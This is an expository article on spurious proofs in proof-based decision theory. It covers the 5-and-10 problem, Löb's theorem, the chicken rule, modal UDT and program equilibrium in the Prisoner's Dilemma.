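Q as written needs exponential time. Slepnev tried and failed to construct a program that writes the self-referential proof down directly, and wondered whether one exists. A commenter sketched a Q that joins two proofs and adds X as the last line. One proof shows that if Q() is a valid proof of X, then X is true, and the other shows that Q() is a valid proof of X. The commenter did not write out either proof.

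### Nesov's diagnosis and the open questions

Nesov traced the harm to two features together. Q accepts only a spurious moral argument, and the agent acts on whatever Q finds. These ensure that if the spurious argument is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem then implies that it is provable. An ordinary proof search, which differs from Q only in accepting any moral argument, would return the natural proof, which derives from the code of U() that action 2 yields 10. Nesov called Q's selectiveness "motivated skepticism" and remarked that such an adviser could argue an agent into doing anything.

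This leaves open whether an agent with an impartial search is safe. A commenter asked about an agent that goes through proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that recommends an action. The commenter wanted to know whether someone could write a world program, with no malicious adviser, that makes a particular spurious proof come first. The commenter also asked whether a world program with a halting oracle could keep an agent with the same oracle from confirming the genuine statement. Slepnev did not know the answer to either question.

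Another commenter tried several times to answer the question about proof length. In each attempt, the world program itself searches for proofs about the agent, up to some large length, and sets the payoffs according to what it finds. The commenter wanted the recommendation of action 1 to have a short proof and any recommendation of action 2 to have a very long one. Slepnev objected that the Löbian step no longer works in an early version, because a proof that recommends action 1 makes its conclusion true only if the agent acts on it, and the agent might have found another recommendation earlier.

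The commenter then had the world program falsify every rival recommendation it found, by paying 1 less than the stated utility for the recommended action and 1 more for any other. A rival proof would now make PA inconsistent. But the Löbian step has to take place inside PA, and PA can't prove its own consistency, so the step still can't rule out a rival proof. In a further version, the world program looked for the recommendation of action 1 first. This made the Löbian step valid, but PA could now prove the recommendation however the agent worked. The world program therefore paid every agent 5 for action 1 and nothing for action 2, so action 1 really was the better choice. The commenter accepted that this did not answer the question.

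In the last attempt, the world program searches for a proof that the agent returns 1, using PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent. If it finds one, action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 0; otherwise, action 2 yields 10. The commenter gave an eleven-step derivation that the agent returns 1. Slepnev questioned a step which assumes that "action 1 yields some utility, and every other action yields less" is incompatible with "some other action is best". If an agent returns 2 and receives 0, then "action 1 yields 1, and any other action yields less" and "action 2 yields 0, and any other action yields at most 0" are both true. Nobody in the thread repaired the step.

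### Long genuine proofs and short spurious ones

Nobody would build Q on purpose, but Slepnev worried more about building something like it by accident. Suppose the else branch of U() runs a long, complicated computation before returning 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to cover this computation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length because it shows that the agent takes action 1 and so doesn't need to cover the else branch.

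Suppose that, just to save time, a programmer has the agent first consider the actions that are likely to have short proofs. The agent looks for a proof that action 1 is best, and turns to action 2 only if it finds none. During the first search it ignores every proof in favor of action 2, as Q does. If there is a proof that action 1 is best, the agent finds it and takes action 1, which makes the proved statement true, so Löb's theorem applies again.

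The spurious proof contains no information about the else branch. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same proof would lead the agent to action 1, which would then be correct. Slepnev observed that the agent would then have chosen correctly because of a spurious proof rather than the natural one. So a good result in one world program does not show that an agent reasons well.

A proof budget makes the problem worse. If the shortest spurious proof has s symbols and the shortest genuine one has g, an agent that acts on the first recommendation it finds, with a budget between s and g, can find only the spurious proof. Raising the budget above g doesn't help if the agent searches in order of length, because it acts on the spurious proof before it reaches the genuine one. Demski and Garrabrant make this point about an agent that considers short proofs first and has no default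 action. In the plain 5-and-10 problem, this agent takes the $10 because the genuine proof is only a few lines long. If a provably equivalent program that is harder to predict replaces U(), they expect the shortest proof to bypass the complicated code and be spurious. They give no derivation, and Slepnev's difficulty about rival proofs applies here too, since the agent would have to prove that no rival proof comes first.

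Slepnev's 2010 agent, which compares everything it finds, can choose the worse action without a spurious proof that the better one is worse. If it can prove "action 1 implies 5" within the budget but not "action 2 implies 10", it takes action 1 and receives 5, as it proved.

### Does the shorter proof mark the real consequence?

In the plain 5-and-10 problem, the genuine proof is the shorter one, so proof length might distinguish genuine consequences from spurious ones. According to a comment under *A model of UDT without proof limits*, another post by Slepnev from March 2012, shorter proofs seem to capture part of what makes a moral argument "natural", but the distinction means little if the rival arguments are of similar length.

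Scott Garrabrant later turned the idea into a conjecture at a MIRI workshop. Suppose the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than any proof of "φ implies not ψ". Then, according to the conjecture, ψ is what would really follow if φ were true. Garrabrant deliberately did not specify exactly what "much shorter" and "would really follow" meant, or which proof system to use. Most participants thought the conjecture had to be false, but many attempts to refute it failed, and they named it the "Trolljecture".

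Slepnev's malicious searcher is not a counterexample to this claim, because Peano arithmetic has a fairly short proof that the agent takes action 1. From that proof, "action 2 implies 10" follows as quickly as "action 2 implies at most 5", since both start from the false premise that the agent takes action 2. A counterexample needs an agent whose choice is hard or impossible to prove.

Sam Eisenstat found one, which *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* presents in this form:

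```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent else 0

def A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A()==1 implies U()==10" else 2
```

No ordinary computer could run these programs, because no finite search can confirm that PA is consistent or that a statement has no proof. PA can still reason about them. On the usual view that PA is consistent, action 1 would pay 10. Yet PA proves that action 1 implies a utility of 0. To see why, suppose within PA that A()==1 and that U() is not 0:

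1. Action 1 pays something other than 0 only if PA is consistent, so PA is consistent.
2. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "A()==1 implies U()==10".
3. PA can check that it has this proof, so it also proves A()==1, and therefore U()==10.
4. As PA is consistent, it does not also prove "A()==1 implies U()==0". Adding the supposition to PA therefore gives a consistent theory.

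So PA plus the supposition proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do this. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means it proves "A()==1 implies U()==0".

PA does not prove that action 1 implies a utility other than 0. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed and action 1 would yield 0. In fact, the agent takes action 2 and receives 5. According to the conjecture, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

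*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* limits the length of the proofs that the agent searches, which answers the possible objection that a missing proof is not the same as a long one. The proof that action 1 implies utility 0 remains fairly short. PA can now also prove that the agent does not take action 1, by following the whole search step by step, and therefore that action 1 implies anything. Such a proof must be longer than the agent's limit, because otherwise the agent could derive "A()==1 implies U()==10" and would take action 1.

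The post locates the fault in step 2, which reasons from the action back to its cause by concluding that if the agent took action 1, its search must have succeeded. The inference is valid, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would have happened. CDT avoids this by removing the links between an action and its causes, and the post argues that logic has no good counterpart to this operation yet. *Troll Bridge* retells the example with a troll who blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason".

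*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to rescue the conjecture by adding both "A()==1" and "PA is consistent" to the axioms before comparing proofs. In Eisenstat's example, a utility of 10 then has a short proof from the code, while a utility of 0 requires a longer proof that uses Gödel's theorem, so the comparison favors the intuitive answer. An update to the post reports that another counterexample by Eisenstat defeats this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* applies the idea differently, using proof length to assign a generalized kind of probability to statements about impossible worlds.

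### Is it only a badly built agent?

One objection is that these examples show only that one can build a bad agent. Q searches for a single statement chosen to do harm, and Slepnev acknowledged that the proof searchers in some earlier posts were well behaved by construction. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* similarly argues that an agent's bad choice is not very interesting if a programmer has hard-coded the agent to look for one arbitrary statement and act on it.

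A reply there describes the 5-and-10 problem as a test for decision algorithms rather than a flaw they all share. An agent that takes the $10 has to consider the case in which it takes the $5, and the test concerns what it should suppose about its own reasoning in that case. Usually one has to alter an algorithm to make it fail, and how it fails may be instructive. This seems a fair account of Slepnev's Q. The reply about bad design is less convincing for agents with a fallback action or an agent that considers the easier action first, because in both cases a reasonable design decision is enough to cause the failure.

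Some critics blame the use of the logical "if" for a question about what would have happened. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* calls the bug quite specific and thinks it is fairly easy to avoid with another formalism. That is true of the 5-and-10 problem on its own. In *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, the agent proves things about modified copies of itself, one that simply takes the $5 and one that simply takes the $10. Each copy is trivial to analyze, so Löb's theorem doesn't yield a spurious proof, and the agent takes the $10.

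A commenter replied that this is basically CDT, and so might fail on the problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve. By the post's own account, its agent would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players read each other's code and the opponent cooperates only if its cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. Substitution avoids spurious proofs by giving up the search for hidden dependencies, which was the main attraction of proof search. It is difficult to avoid spurious proofs and still keep that search.

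### Adding a little randomness

A commenter on Slepnev's 2012 post proposed letting the agent change its mind with some tiny probability. Every action would then be possible, so a statement about an action the agent doesn't intend to take would no longer be vacuously true. The agent would compare the expected utility given each action, rather than what each action logically implies.

Slepnev asked how many independent sources of randomness the world program would contain. Take Newcomb's problem, and suppose that an agent that intends action 1 returns 2 by chance in 1% of cases. If the two calls to the agent draw on separate random sources, the forecast is action 1 in 99% of cases, whatever the choice turns out to be:

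| | Expected utility, separate sources | Expected utility, shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Choice is action 1 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Choice is action 2 | $991,000 | $1,000 |

With separate sources, action 2 looks better by $1,000, as in CDT. With a shared source, the agent gets the right answer, but only because whoever wrote the problem connected both calls to the same source. This in effect tells the agent where its copies are, which a proof-searching agent is supposed to find out for itself.

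The commenter answered that every physical agent has some uncorrelated randomness in its output, so a theory that can't handle it is useless. Slepnev replied that proof-searching agents handle random worlds well, because the algorithm's output is still a logical fact correlated with many physical facts. Slepnev objected only to relying on randomness to remove spurious proofs.

Demski and Garrabrant add that uncertainty often doesn't prevent the spurious proof. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can reason the same way about the case where it does. Randomness may also lead an agent to expect the wrong consequences from an action. For example, an agent that almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, may conclude that going right leads to disaster because it would be insane if it went right. Its reasoning is faulty if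 this conclusion is why it always goes left.

Another approach is for the agent to deliberately try each action now and then and learn from the results. This works better, but the agent learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. For example, suppose such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might go unforeseen or unpunished, so the agent would learn that stealing benefits it, even though the interviewer would reject an agent with a policy of stealing.

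Such experiments help only if the agent cannot predict them. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a way to ensure this without random numbers, which is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which action it will take. The diagonal step applies the same idea to proofs.

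## Keeping the agent from proving its own choice

The diagonal step is a rule added to the start of an agent program. If the proof system proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent immediately takes that action. This is the opposite of what happened in the 5-and-10 problem, where the agent mistakenly took the $5 once it had proved that it would.

The agent never applies the rule if the proof system is sound, so the rule never makes it take a disastrous action. If the system proved "A() is not a", the agent would return a, and the system would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system never does. The rule therefore changes only what the system can prove. The system can't prove that the agent won't take any given action, so it can't use such a proof to derive arbitrary utilities for that action.

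### The model with a halting oracle

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built an agent around this rule. Nesov had formulated it that April, and later pointed out that it gives a much neater result if the agent has a halting oracle. The agent uses the oracle only to find out whether a statement has a proof in a formal system S, such as PA. It asks whether a program that searches through all the proofs in S for that statement ever halts. The search program doesn't call the oracle itself, so the agent never needs the oracle to answer questions about programs that use it, which no halting oracle can do in general. In outline:

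```
def A():
    for a in (1, 2):
        if S proves "A() != a":
            return a
    for a in (1, 2):
        find a u such that S proves "A()==a implies U()==u"
        if there is none, give up
    return the a with the largest u
```

The first loop is the diagonal step. The second finds one utility for each action, and the last line picks the action with the highest utility. If some action has no provable utility, Slepnev's algorithm fails.

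In Newcomb's problem, two lemmas show that the agent takes one box:

- **Lemma 1.** S proves that action 1 implies 1,000,000 and that action 2 implies 1,000. Both proofs use only the code of U().
- **Lemma 2.** S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it also proved that action 1 implies 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. The diagonal step would then return 1, so S would have proved a falsehood.

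The agent therefore passes the first loop, finds 1,000,000 and 1,000 in the second, and returns 1.

Slepnev originally wrote that S would be inconsistent if the diagonal step were triggered, and changed this to "unsound" after a commenter objected. The difference matters because S cannot always confirm what an agent with an oracle does. For the first action the agent checks, consistency is enough. If S proves "A() is not 1", S can also verify that this proof exists and that the agent therefore returns 1, which is a contradiction. The agent checks action 2 only if there is no proof about action 1, and S can't establish that without assuming its own consistency. Another commenter showed that for action 2, it is enough that S stays consistent when "S is consistent" is added as an axiom. Both conditions hold if S is sound.

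As with the 2010 agent, the argument relies on an assumption that the agent's own system can't prove, in this case that S is sound. One reader thought the argument refuted itself, since it proves that A() does not return 2, and an agent that found this proof would return 2. But the agent can't reproduce the proof without that assumption. Someone working in set theory can prove that PA is sound and that an agent using PA takes one box, but the agent can't. If the agent used set theory, the observer would have to assume that set theory is sound.

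A program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem, but Slepnev's agent is more interesting because the same code works in many worlds. These include the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy and any world program that S can prove equivalent to one the agent handles. Slepnev describes the agent as optimal relative to S, meaning that if S proves some action is optimal, the agent returns it. Unlike the 2010 agent, the oracle agent does not depend on a proof budget N, an arbitrary number that nobody could derive from the world program.

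A commenter saw a broader result here. Since S never refutes "A() returns a", adding that statement to S gives a consistent theory of what would follow from a, even if the agent doesn't take that action. The commenter then decided that this was less impressive than it looked. One could get similar theories by replacing the agent, wherever it occurs in the world, with an equivalent program that S cannot analyze, but finding all those places is the hard part of the problem.

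### How far the search must reach without an oracle

An agent without an oracle has to replace both loops with limited searches. Let N be the greatest length of the proofs about utilities that it searches, and M the greatest length of the proofs that it searches in the diagonal step. It might seem natural to make them equal, but M has to be larger. Suppose the agent could find proofs of two conflicting statements, each with at most N symbols:

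1. A()==a implies U()==u.
2. A()==a implies U()==v, where v is different from u.

As with the 2010 agent, the two proofs together prove that A() is not a. The combined proof has at most 2N + c symbols, where c is the length of the lines that join them. If M is at least 2N + c, the diagonal step finds this combined proof and the agent returns a. Because the agent uses no oracle, PA can also prove that A() returns a, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent and the genuine proofs fit within N, the agent finds only the genuine utilities.

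For example, suppose N is 1,000, c is 50, and the genuine proof for action 1 has 400 symbols. A spurious proof of 900 symbols would lead to a refutation of action 1 that is at most 1,350 symbols long. A diagonal search up to 1,000 symbols could miss this refutation, but a search up to 2,050 would find it.

The 2010 agent is safe in Newcomb's problem without a diagonal step because it compares every utility it finds. An agent with the diagonal step can stop at the first utility it finds for each action, and the utility it finds for the action it rejects is also genuine.

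This protection depends on the length of the genuine proof. Let g be that length and s the length of a spurious proof for the same action. The refutation has about s + g + c symbols. If g is larger than N but the refutation still fits within M, the agent can find neither proof, so it has no utility for that action. If the refutation is longer than M, the argument doesn't rule out the spurious proof. With N at 1,000 and M at 2,050, a genuine proof of 5,000 symbols offers no protection. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world that runs a long computation before rewarding the better action, which can produce this situation.

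Raising M doesn't always help, because M is part of the agent's code. If the genuine proof has to analyze that code, a larger M may make the proof longer. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the genuine proofs treat A() as an unknown number.

### Letting the proofs set the limit

Whoever writes such an agent needs to know roughly how long the genuine proofs are. *A model of UDT without proof limits* removes this requirement by having the agent choose the limit after it has found its first proofs:

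1. Search for proofs of "A()==a implies U()==u" until there is at least one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one of "A() is not a". If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the largest utility from step 1.

Slepnev tests this in a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. Suppose that in step 1 the agent finds a spurious proof that action 2 implies a payoff of 0. A proof has to state its conclusion, which includes the code of U(), so L is probably larger than the length of that code. A limit of 10^L then leaves ample room for the genuine proof that action 2 implies a payoff of 10, and for the few lines that combine the two into a proof that the agent doesn't take action 2. In step 2 the agent finds this combined proof and returns 2, which makes the proof's conclusion false. A sound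 system can't prove something false, so the agent never finds the spurious proof.

The agent can still fail if the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one. Slepnev expected that somebody could construct a fair problem with this property, but had not found one. The argument also depends on how U() is written and may not hold for another program with the same output. Slepnev accepted this because two constant programs that return the same value can represent different decision problems.

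The agent needs no oracle, but it is far from practical. With L at 100, step 2 checks every string of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. A commenter asked whether a limit of L + 1 would be enough. It would block any spurious proof that works by first refuting the action, since the refutation would be part of the proof and therefore shorter. Nobody in the discussion produced another kind of spurious proof, and Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice. The larger limit makes it easier to prove things about the agent. It also keeps the proofs of conflicting claims far apart in length, whereas with L + 1 the agent might act on a proof of length L when a conflicting proof has length L + 10.

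*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) independently proposes nearly the same design. For each action, its agent searches proofs in order of length for a utility or a refutation of the action. If it finds a refutation, it takes the action at once. If it finds a utility, it finishes checking proofs of that length and moves on to the next action. Suppose the shortest proof of a utility for some action has n symbols. Then no refutation of that action has n symbols or fewer, because the agent would find it and take the action, making PA inconsistent. The agent could accept a spurious utility only if its proof were shorter than any proof that goes by way of a refutation. The post suggests searching a further 100 symbols or so for more protection. Nesov later pointed out that the idea already existed as the "chicken rule". The guarantee is close to that of the L + 1 version and much weaker than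 that of the 10^L version.

### The version in provability logic

Slepnev later restated the oracle agent in provability logic, where letters stand for whole statements and □ means "PA proves". Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, explains how to translate programs into formulas. Suppose a world pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent returns 1 if PA proves that action 1 implies 10, and otherwise returns 2. Let a be "A() returns 1" and u be "U() returns 10". The code of the two programs then gives:

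a ↔ □(a → u)

u ↔ a

Replacing u with a in the first line gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so □(a → a) is true. Therefore a is true, and the agent takes action 1.

This is an equation with *a* on both sides, and such equations do not always have a solution. A theorem of provability logic guarantees one, unique up to provable equivalence, if every *a* on the right is inside a box. This condition reflects the fact that an agent can't run the world that contains it. The agent can only prove things about the world, so the world appears in the agent's formula only inside boxes. The world can run the agent, so *a* may appear outside a box in the world's formula. An ordinary program can find the solution and check whether it is true, so it can work out what these agents would do, even though the agents themselves need a halting oracle.

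The full version has a finite list of actions and a finite, ranked list of outcomes. For every pair, it checks whether PA proves that the action implies the outcome, and it takes the action that provably implies the best outcome. It works without a diagonal step. The 2011 agent needs that step because it looks for a single utility for each action, and might otherwise find a spurious one and stop. This agent looks at every provable outcome, so the guarantee for the 2010 agent carries over, with a finite list of outcomes in place of the proof budget.

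The diagonal step is still there implicitly. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that this action implies the best outcome on the list. The agent would then take the action, unless another action also provably implied the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, with only $1,000,000 and $1,000 on the list and ties going to the lower-numbered action, PA does prove that the agent takes one box, so it also proves that taking both boxes (action 2) implies $1,000,000. This spurious statement does no harm because it only ties with the genuine statement that taking one box implies $1,000,000.

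In the logical translation, a problem is provably extensional if PA proves that any two agents with the same output get the same outcome. This is a formal counterpart of Slepnev's "fair". For every such problem, there is a true axiom that makes the agent optimal when it searches for proofs in PA plus that axiom. The axiom can state what each action leads to. No single version of the agent is optimal in all of these problems, because for any version there is a world where only agents that act differently from it get a good outcome.

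The result doesn't extend to worlds where the reward depends on whether PA proves what the agent will do. Suppose one world rewards the agent only if PA proves that it takes action 1, and another only if PA proves that it takes action 2. An agent that always takes action 1 wins in the first world, and one that always takes action 2 wins in the second, but no single agent defined by a modal formula can win in both. PA can prove that if it were inconsistent, every statement of the form "PA proves X" would be true, so the agent's formula would give the same answer in both worlds. If PA also proved that the agent takes action 1 in one world and action 2 in the other, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

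### Knowing the order of the search

Starting with the best outcome has the same effect as the diagonal step, which raises the question of whether another order would also work. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, studied agents with an oracle and no explicit diagonal step. For each action, the agent has an ordered list of possible utilities. It asks the oracle, for each utility in turn, whether PA proves that the action implies that utility, and records the first one for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the largest recorded utility.

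For each action, the agent records either the true utility or the first one on its list. If PA proves a false utility for an action, it refutes the action, so it proves every utility for it and the agent stops at the first. PA can prove this fact about the agent, and that can lead the agent to a bad choice. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose that the list for the $10 bill starts with 0 and the list for the $5 bill starts with 5:

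1. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10.
2. The agent then records 0 for the $10. It records 5 for the $5, since 5 is both the true utility and the first on the list.
3. So it takes the $5, and therefore doesn't take the $10.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10.

If the list for the $10 starts with 10, step 2 no longer works and the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen gives a rule for predicting the agent's choice using only the true utilities and the first entry on each list. One action *dominates* another if its true utility and its first entry are both larger than the other's first entry. The agent takes the one action that dominates every action with a higher true utility and isn't dominated by any action with a lower one. In the example, the $5 dominates the $10 because its true utility and first entry are both 5, which is more than the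 $10's first entry of 0.

An order therefore guarantees the best choice in every world only if each list starts with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol that ranks above all utilities. Benson-Tilsen presents this result under the heading "Playing chicken is the only way to win". Suppose the lowest first entry is f, for action b, and some other action yields more than f. That other action then dominates b, so the agent never takes b, even if b is worth far more. Starting each list at the top prevents this in the same way as the diagonal step, because a refuted action would look like the best one.

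A more general argument covers any agent that halts whatever its oracle answers, and that learns about the world only by asking whether an action provably implies a utility. Take a world with two actions, each with a fixed utility. For each action, the oracle confirms only the true utility, unless PA refutes the action, in which case it confirms every utility. Suppose the agent takes action 1 when PA refutes both actions, and also when PA refutes only action 2. PA can then prove that if PA refutes action 2, the agent takes action 1 and so doesn't take action 2. By Löb's theorem, PA refutes action 2, and the agent never takes it. This argument doesn't depend on the true utility of action 2, so the agent rejects action 2 even when its utility is very high.

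To do well in all such worlds, the agent must therefore take action 2 when PA refutes only action 2. If PA refutes neither action, the agent must take the one with the larger utility. This agent applies the diagonal step to each action and then maximizes utility, as UDT does in this setting. With more than two actions, the order in which the agent checks them may depend only on the true utilities of those it has already checked.

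The argument assumes that PA can prove the true consequence of each action. This assumption often fails when a world contains a second agent with its own oracle. PA can't prove its own consistency, and if PA were inconsistent, that oracle would confirm every statement. PA may therefore be unable to prove what the second agent does. Slepnev likewise had no good solution for games between different agents.

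Benson-Tilsen was not entirely satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, either. The obvious counterpart is to take any action with probability zero, but in one framework this may give the action only an infinitesimal probability.

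### Odd pictures of the rejected action

The diagonal step never fires, but PA can't prove this, and the agent's view of the actions it rejects depends on that gap in what PA can prove. A model of PA is any collection of objects with addition and multiplication that satisfies all the axioms. The ordinary numbers form one model, and non-standard models also contain extra objects larger than every ordinary number. PA proves exactly those statements that hold in every model. Since PA doesn't prove its own consistency, "PA proves a contradiction" holds in some non-standard models. In such a model, one of the extra objects meets the arithmetical definition of a proof, although it doesn't correspond to any real proof.

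Suppose the agent takes action 2 in a simple problem. PA proves that action 1 implies some utility if the implication holds in every model of PA where the agent takes action 1. In a model where the diagonal step doesn't fire, the agent compares the genuine utilities and takes action 2. So it takes action 1 only in models where "PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1" holds and the diagonal step fires. When the agent considers action 1, it is in effect considering worlds where it takes action 1 because the diagonal step fired.

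This usually does no harm, because most worlds pay the same whatever the agent's reason. The following version of the 5-and-10 problem is an exception:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    return 0 if PA proves "A() != 1" else 10
```

If PA is sound and the agent takes action 1, then PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take action 1, so the agent gets 10. But the agent takes action 2. Let C be the statement "if A() returns 1, then PA proves that A() doesn't return 1".

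1. Suppose PA proves C. It then also proves that action 1 implies 0, from the code of U().
2. Suppose A() returns 1. Either the diagonal step fired for action 1, or the agent compared utilities and action 1 came out best.
3. In the first case, PA proves that A() doesn't return 1.
4. In the second case, the agent found 5 for action 2, because a different figure would have refuted action 2 and the diagonal step would have returned 2. So it must have found a utility other than 0 for action 1. Together with step 1, this also refutes action 1.
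5. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

PA therefore proves that action 1 implies 0, and the agent settles for 5. The agent gets no warning that anything has gone wrong, because it finds exactly one utility for each action. In a world whose payoffs PA can't determine, it would fail to find a utility and give up. Eisenstat's example in the previous section is similar. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* says that one might reasonably be unsure between the two outcomes there, but calls it surprising that the method is certain of the less intuitive one.

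This world is not fair in Slepnev's sense, because its payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent returns. The example therefore doesn't contradict the results for fair problems, but it shows that "optimal relative to S" can differ from what most people would call optimal. An agent with a stronger proof system avoids this problem here, but would fail in a similar world that refers to the stronger system.

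*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* raises a different objection, about facts correlated with the agent's choice. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and brain scans let us prove that it will picture 5. If it chose 10, it would have pictured 10, which contradicts what we proved. Choosing 10 would therefore imply anything, because anything follows from a contradiction. According to the post, the diagonal step doesn't help, because nobody has directly proved which number the agent will choose. The post makes the same point about a predictor whose forecast someone can work out in advance.

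The objection seems to fail for an agent with an oracle. "The agent pictures only 5" and "if it chooses 10, it pictures 10" together prove that it doesn't choose 10. The agent would detect this proof and choose 10, so a sound system can't prove both statements. The objection does apply to an agent whose diagonal search is too short to reach the combined proof. The post's more general complaint is that the rule only avoids one contradiction and doesn't define what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The version of the 5-and-10 problem above supports that complaint.

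### Utilities that are real numbers

In its last step, the 2011 agent picks the largest utility, so it must be able to tell which of two numbers is larger. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) points out that this fails for real numbers, because no general method decides whether two real numbers are equal, even with an oracle. Real numbers also have no standard written form, so the definitions of two utilities may refer to A(), and which is larger may depend on what the agent does.

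The post solves this by having the agent look for lower bounds on utility. For a fixed time t, the agent collects proofs of statements of the form "A()==a implies U()>=u", where u is a fraction in standard form, then takes the action with the largest u. If the system is sound, the agent receives at least the u it acts on, so with a large enough t it takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason as the 2010 agent. This agent doesn't need an oracle or a diagonal step, but it again depends on an arbitrary limit. If t is too small, the bounds may not be precise enough to show which action is better.

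A commenter suggested finding both a lower and an upper bound for each action's utility, and acting once the ranges no longer overlap. The original poster replied that this reintroduces spurious proofs. If the agent quickly proves that it doesn't take action 1, it can prove that action 1 yields exactly 0 and action 2 exactly 1,000, and take both boxes. Adding the diagonal step prevents this, so the agent needs either a time limit or the diagonal step, but not both. Comparing ranges works only if the utilities differ, because the ranges of two equal utilities always overlap.

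Slepnev wondered whether an agent could avoid particular numbers by proving statements such as "if one box yields some utility, then two boxes yield less". That exact form didn't seem to work, but Slepnev left open whether a variant would.

### Changing the question instead

Some proposals avoid a diagonal step by changing what the agent proves things about. A commenter on the 2011 model suggested ranking everything the agent knows. To consider an action, the agent would first assume it takes that action, then add its other knowledge in order of rank, discarding whatever leads to a contradiction. The code of A() would rank last, so the agent would discard it before anything else. Slepnev replied that the hard part is separating the world's code from the agent's, because nobody knows how to find all the parts of the world that depend on the agent.

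The method in *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* faces the same difficulty. Its agent reasons about modified copies of itself, each of which makes a fixed choice in one situation and otherwise behaves like the original, so the method also covers games with several decisions. Its author defended it as a way for agents that prove things about themselves to handle even very simple decisions, not as a solution to the hard problems. The method deliberately ignores any difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it in advance, a difference that matters when other players can read the agent's code.

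Benson-Tilsen had considered a similar method in 2014, in which the agent proves what utility would result from running each of various other programs in its place. In fair worlds, this method gives the right utility for every action and avoids spurious proofs. Benson-Tilsen still used only proofs about the agent's own output, because the aim was to understand agents that can recognize other copies of themselves by deduction.

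## Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Several earlier arguments, including the one that the agent in the 5-and-10 problem takes the $5, applied Löb's theorem to agents that can only find proofs up to a certain length. But Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and the proof might be too long for the agent to find. While studying a game between two programs that read each other's code, researchers worked out how long the proof needs to be.

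### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could get more by switching to a different program while the other's stays the same.

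Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so both submitting Tennenholtz's program is a program equilibrium.

The cooperation is fragile because renaming one variable can end it. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that two earlier authors each proposed the same test for identical code in the 1980s. One wrote it in BASIC and the other as a formula of recursion theory, so their programs would not have recognized each other. A program could carry a list of acceptable opponents, but its programmer would have to anticipate each one. It could also run its opponent's code, but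 two such programs would simulate each other forever.

In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev, writing as Cousin_it, proposed using proofs instead. Programs A and B each have access to both source codes. Each program searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof that A and B return the same value, and cooperates if it finds one. The two may use different proof systems and different length limits. Slepnev thought that they would cooperate, but had studied the subject for only four days and warned that the proof of this was probably wrong or incomplete.

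The rule is safe against a program that always defects. A proof within A's length limit that the outputs match would make A cooperate, and the outputs would then differ, so a sound system contains no such proof. A therefore defects, and the outputs do match, although A cannot prove this within its limit.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a simpler program, FairBot, which has no limit on proof length. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. They credit Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate. Their version of the proof treats the two players as different programs. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates and B the statement that FairBot 2 does:

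1. From the code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so by step 1 both are true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

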